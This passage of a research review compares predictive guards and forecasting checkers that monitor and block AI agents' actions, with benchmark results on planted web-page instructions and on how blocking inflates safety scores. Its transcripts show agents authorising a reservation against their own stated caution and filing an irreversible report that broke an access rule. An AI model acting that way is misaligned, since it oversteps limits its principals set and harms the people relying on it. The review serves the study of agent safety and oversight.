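3. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation and a suggestion, revises its plan and proposes another action, which SafePred checks in turn.

Chen and colleagues tested whether forecasts of violations change what an agent does, using GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. On 100 tasks from the safety benchmark OS-Harm, the agent complied with the rules 99% of the time, up from 87%, and completed 35% of the tasks, up from 22%. On WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%.

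Very little of this is evidence about delayed harm. The researchers class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks carry a long-term risk, such as a password stored in plain text, and the agent already complied in 41 of them without a guard:

| Guard | Complied with the rules | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 of 44 | 10 of 44 |
| General safety prompt | 44 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
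| HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current state | 41 of 44 | 3 of 44 |
| SafePred | 44 of 44 | 11 of 44 |

The last figure is corrected from the paper, which gives SafePred's completion rate on these 44 tasks as 35.0%. That is the rate for all 100 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 produces it. Subtracting the tasks completed among the other 56 from the total completed leaves 11. So on the tasks where foresight should matter most, SafePred prevented three violations and added one completed task. The general safety prompt prevented the same number of violations, but the agent then completed almost no tasks.

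When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term prediction, compliance fell back to its unguarded level. This is consistent with the prediction mattering, but the difference was three tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

SafePred's higher completion rate across all 100 tasks probably comes from its rule against actions that don't advance the task, rather than from foresight about violations. Because of this rule, the predictor also gives GPT-4o useful feedback when the agent is making no progress.

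In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called Vanguard to do the forecasting itself. In their example, updating a graphics driver for one job would break software the agent set up for an earlier one. Vanguard first writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next, then uses the summary and the history to label the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the unsafe label leads to a block, and the agent gets no advice on what to do instead.

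During training, each forecast earned the reward

r = (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · usefulness

where similarity measures how well the forecast matches what really happened, and usefulness is mainly how often the guard reached the right label after reading it. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so a forecast had to be both faithful and helpful.

Vanguard reduced the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes across four benchmarks from 39.7% to 7.1%. The largest drop, from 84.2% to 7.5%, was on LPS-Bench, which tests whether computer-use agents notice risks while planning long tasks. Only AgentDojo also measured performance on harmless tasks, and the agent completed 68.0% of them both with and without Vanguard. LPS-Bench has no such figure, so we can't tell how much harmless work Vanguard stopped there.

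DreamGuard works without a language model's written reasoning. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, use a small recurrent network that keeps a compressed record of the run, predicts its own next internal state and derives two scores from it. One estimates whether the proposed action is itself harmful, and the other whether the run is heading towards harm. To train the second score, they label a step that comes d steps before the first harmful action with

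exp(−(d − 1) / ρ)

as long as d is within a fixed limit. If ρ were 2, the three steps before the harm would have the labels 0.37, 0.61 and 1. The network thus learns to give a weak warning early and a stronger one later. DreamGuard then lets the action pass, holds it or blocks it, all in about 25 milliseconds.

On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe runs. However, its network had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and the percentages suggest a test of only about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. On the three benchmarks it had not trained on, the false alarm rate ranged from 9.8% to 29.4%.

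An early intervention doesn't prove that a system foresaw the harm, because the system may raise alarms in most runs, safe or unsafe. On one benchmark, DreamGuard intervened before the harm in 34.8% of unsafe runs. A version without the first stage of training did so in 63.0%, but it also raised an alarm in 92.0% of safe runs.

Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred on SafetyDrift. It flagged 37.0% of the unsafe runs and 44.4% of the safe ones, which is worse than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the warnings were scored on finished runs, where no agent could respond to SafePred's advice. But the result suggests that the 99% on OS-Harm comes more from that advice, or from the OS-Harm benchmark itself, than from accurate forecasts.

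### Advice and vetoes

The three guards each combine a forecast with a way of using it, so we can't tell from their overall results which part helped. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by having four models act in two environments under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, forecasts were advisory, so the agent could ask for one and then do as it liked. In the third, they were binding, and a checker blocked proposed actions it judged too risky and returned them to the agent for revision. Each model made the forecasts for its own actions.

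The table shows scores from HarnessAudit, an environment of digital office work. The safety score, out of 100, measures how well the agent keeps to limits on tools, files and information flow. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Acting model | No forecasts: safety / completion | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
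| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Binding forecasts raised the safety score of all four models. GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra paid for this with lower completion, while Qwen lost only about one point. Advisory forecasts made little difference to safety, and two models scored slightly lower with them. (Qwen's safety score without forecasts was 78.8 and 77.4 in two further comparisons, so a change of two points may be chance.)

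The results in IS-Bench, a simulated household, are less encouraging. The best measure there is the share of tasks that the agent completed safely, as far as the benchmark could confirm. With binding forecasts, this share rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM and changed little for the other two models.

In the household environment, GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for a forecast in the advisory condition, yet its share of safe completions fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. Forecasts cannot have caused this drop, so either it was chance or having the option in the prompt changed the agent's behaviour. The other changes of about five points in this environment could have the same explanation.

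With binding checks, agents in the office environment also used about 850,000 tokens per task on average, 6.3 times as many as without forecasts. In the household environment, they used 3.2 times as many.

In the office environment, agents consulted a forecast in 25% to 47% of tasks, depending on the model, and then changed their proposed action about nine times out of ten. But Zhao and colleagues recorded changes from an unsafe action to a safe one at rates of only 0% to 20%. Some of the original actions may already have been safe, leaving nothing to correct. Still, counting every changed action would greatly overstate how useful the forecasts were.

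The forecasts themselves were part of the problem. In a separate test on recorded runs, the predictors' recall often fell beyond the first step, though their accuracy held up. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, was an exception, and its recall stayed fairly stable when it judged later risks directly. A checker with poor recall beyond the next step can still block an action that breaks a rule immediately, but it will often miss one that leads to a violation later, such as locking the database.

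### Safety gains from wrong forecasts

To find out whether the content of a forecast mattered, the researchers altered it before it reached the agent and the checker. In the most drastic version they inverted it, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky. In another, they replaced the forecast with the observed result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment, a sandbox. These are the safety and completion scores in the office environment:

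| What the binding check used | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Inverting the forecasts raised the agents' safety scores, though it should have lowered them if safety depended on correct forecasts. The likely reason is that most actions are safe, so an inverted checker blocks most of what an agent tries to do. It would stop the database agent from reading the disk usage or taking a snapshot. It would allow the lock, but an agent stuck on the first step may never propose it. The database would then stay intact but unconverted, and the agent would get a perfect safety score.

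Some of the gains from predictive guards may come from obstruction and delay instead of foresight, because a blocked agent takes fewer actions and so has fewer opportunities to break a rule. With normal forecasts, GLM gained ten points of safety and lost eight of completion, which fits this explanation at least in part. Qwen's result does not fit it well, because blocking actions regardless of their risk is unlikely to have raised safety by eight points while lowering completion by only one. Its normal forecasts must have identified some of the right actions to block.

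The researchers also replaced the explanation in the forecast with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Qwen's safety score rose further, to 88.6, but its completion score fell to 71.9. They take this as a sign that safety gains don't depend on what the forecast contains. However, they left the verdict of risky or not risky in place, so a real forecast could still determine which actions were blocked. The agent lost only the explanation, and not knowing why an action failed the check makes it harder to fix, which would explain the unfinished tasks.

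A cleaner comparison, which none of the published conditions makes, would block actions at random at the same rate as the normal checker. Any safety gain from random blocking would be due to blocking alone, and any further gain from the normal checker would measure the value of the forecasts.

The content of the forecasts clearly mattered for Gemini. Its safety score was ten points higher with sandbox results than with normal forecasts, and its completion score was slightly higher too. Removing, replacing or garbling the explanation lowered both scores. This is the study's best evidence that an agent can use better information about consequences to work more safely, but it comes from only one of the three models.

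Qwen and GLM did no better with sandbox results than with normal forecasts, and violations remained. The agents may not have ignored good evidence, because the sandbox carried out only the proposed action and then applied whatever safety checks were available. A one-step test like this would not detect a problem with locking the database at 90 GB.

### Risks the agent already knows about

A forecast can't help much if the agent has already thought of the risk. In one transcript from Zhao and colleagues, an agent without forecasts turns off an electric fan before cleaning it. In another, an agent handling a group reservation writes that it would be safer to check with the vendor before authorising anything. It then authorises and submits the reservation without waiting for the vendor's answer, reasoning that the records already confirm the budget and availability.

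The second agent wrote down the relevant consideration and decided against it. That may have been a fair judgement, since waiting would have taken time. But computer-use agents showed the same pattern when they acted against their own reasoning. In Stanovich's terms, this is a failure of override rather than detection, so more forecasts of the same risk would have given the agent no new information.

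Forecasts can also reassure agents. One agent had prepared a compliance report and noted that filing it would be irreversible, so it asked for a forecast. The predictor found no violations, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The agent had asked at the right time, but the forecast missed a breach of an access rule, which the benchmark then recorded.

In a fourth transcript, the agent responded properly to a forecast, but the forecast still failed to prevent a violation. A household agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The checker blocked the action and advised switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulation had no way to do this. The agent then proposed pouring again. The hazard had not changed, but this time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, even though its output still described the strip as live. The agent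 poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

### Agents with an exact copy of the environment

An agent has good reason to ignore wrong forecasts. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues removed that reason in part of their 2026 study, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. Before each step, an agent could either act or simulate an action. In two board games, a navigation task and a robot-arm task, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so every prediction was correct. For questions about pictures, the simulator was a video generator that could make mistakes.

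Here are the results for six of the nine models on the tasks with an exact copy:

| Model | Runs in which it simulated at least once | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

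Six of the nine models did worse when they had the simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models did better, by one or two points. How often the models used it varied widely and was lowest on the picture questions, where five models used it in fewer than 1% of cases and GPT-5 never did.

Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts. They describe three kinds of failure: agents simulated the wrong thing, misinterpreted the result, or understood it and had no settled way of acting on it. On the tasks with an exact copy, agents often went round in loops or kept revising their plans without making progress. (GPT-4o helped to sort the cases into categories, so the exact proportions are uncertain.)

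Requiring agents to simulate before acting made the results even worse. Runs with more simulations also failed more often, but this is only a correlation, and agents naturally simulate more when a task is hard.

The design may have put simulation at a disadvantage. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns, just as a real one does. An agent that simulated each action before taking it could take only half as many real actions. This could account for some of the losses, particularly when simulation was compulsory.

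Even a perfect simulator may not be enough in Sokoban, because it gives the agent the box's position after a push but the agent still has to recognise a dead end. GPT-5-mini simulated in 88% of its games and solved none of them, compared with 3% without the simulator. GPT-5 improved from 6% to 14% with the simulator, although it simulated in only about one game in seven.

The researchers also noticed that agents tend to simulate a single guess to confirm it. They suggest simulating several options and comparing the results. The database agent, for example, would simulate both "lock now" and "move the backup first" as far as the conversion. If it simulated only one step of "lock now", it would learn only that the lock works.

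### Training, newer models and reasons not to simulate

These are results for particular models that nobody had trained to use forecasts. Training might close the gap, and the work on Vanguard provides some evidence that it can. Xiong and colleagues compared several versions of the guard on three of their benchmarks:

| Version of the guard | Average rate of unsafe outcomes | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
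|---|---|---|
| Full version | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| No forecast at run time | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for similarity to the real future | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| Real future supplied in place of the forecast | 5.2% | 68.0% |

Training the guard only to predict the future as accurately as possible gave much worse results than also rewarding forecasts that led to correct judgements. Supplying the real future improved the full version by only two points. So once a guard has learned to forecast what its judgement depends on, more accurate forecasts may add little.

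The drop without a forecast is weaker evidence, because removing a step that a model has trained with usually hurts its performance, as removing the simulator did for SPIRAL. The researchers also trained each version only once. The training taught a guard when to block, but the agent would have to learn to choose better actions before it could work without the guard. Qian and colleagues propose training agents directly, with rewards for well-chosen simulations and penalties for repeated ones, but they haven't tested this.

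Newer models may also do better. The most recent model in the simulator study was GPT-5, and the researchers left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. The four models in the study of advice and vetoes are more recent, but they still had most of the same difficulties. However, one model out of three made good use of sandbox results, so it would be rash to generalise to all models.

The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. Many of the limits in the office environment concern immediate violations, such as opening a file without permission, so looking several steps ahead helps little there. Both the gains that SafePred reports and the disappointing results of Zhao and colleagues are therefore weaker evidence about delayed harm than they seem. A better test would contain many tasks like the database conversion, where every action is permitted when the agent takes it and only one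 order of actions succeeds.

Finally, an agent may be right not to simulate. The expected benefit of checking one action is roughly

p · r · u · L − c − (1 − p) · f · D

Here p is the chance that the action leads to a violation, r is the forecast's recall, u is the chance that the agent then does something safe, and L is the loss avoided. Running the simulation incurs a loss c, and a harmless action has a probability f of triggering a false alarm, which causes a delay D.

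Suppose p is 5%, r is 60%, u is 50%, a simulation takes one minute, and one harmless action in ten triggers a false alarm that wastes ten minutes. If a wrongly locked database takes 600 minutes to restore, simulating the lock before applying it saves about 9 minutes on average and takes about 2. If the worst outcome is ten minutes of extra work, simulating the action saves about 9 seconds and still takes 2 minutes. An agent that simulated every action would waste most of its effort, which may partly explain why compulsory simulation did so badly.

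By this standard, it was reasonable for GPT-5 to ignore the video generator, since it answered 68% of the picture questions correctly with or without access to it. Its limited use of the simulator in Sokoban is harder to justify, because the simulator was perfect, a single push could make the puzzle unsolvable, and GPT-5 was losing nearly all of its games.

GPT-5.6-Terra consulted no forecasts in the household tasks, and that choice is harder to judge. It completed 95% of the tasks but only 22% with confirmed safety, so there were clearly hazards to look for. Yet when the forecasts were binding, it completed only 26% safely, compared with 27.5% when it had no forecasts, so the forecasts may not have been good enough to be worth requesting.
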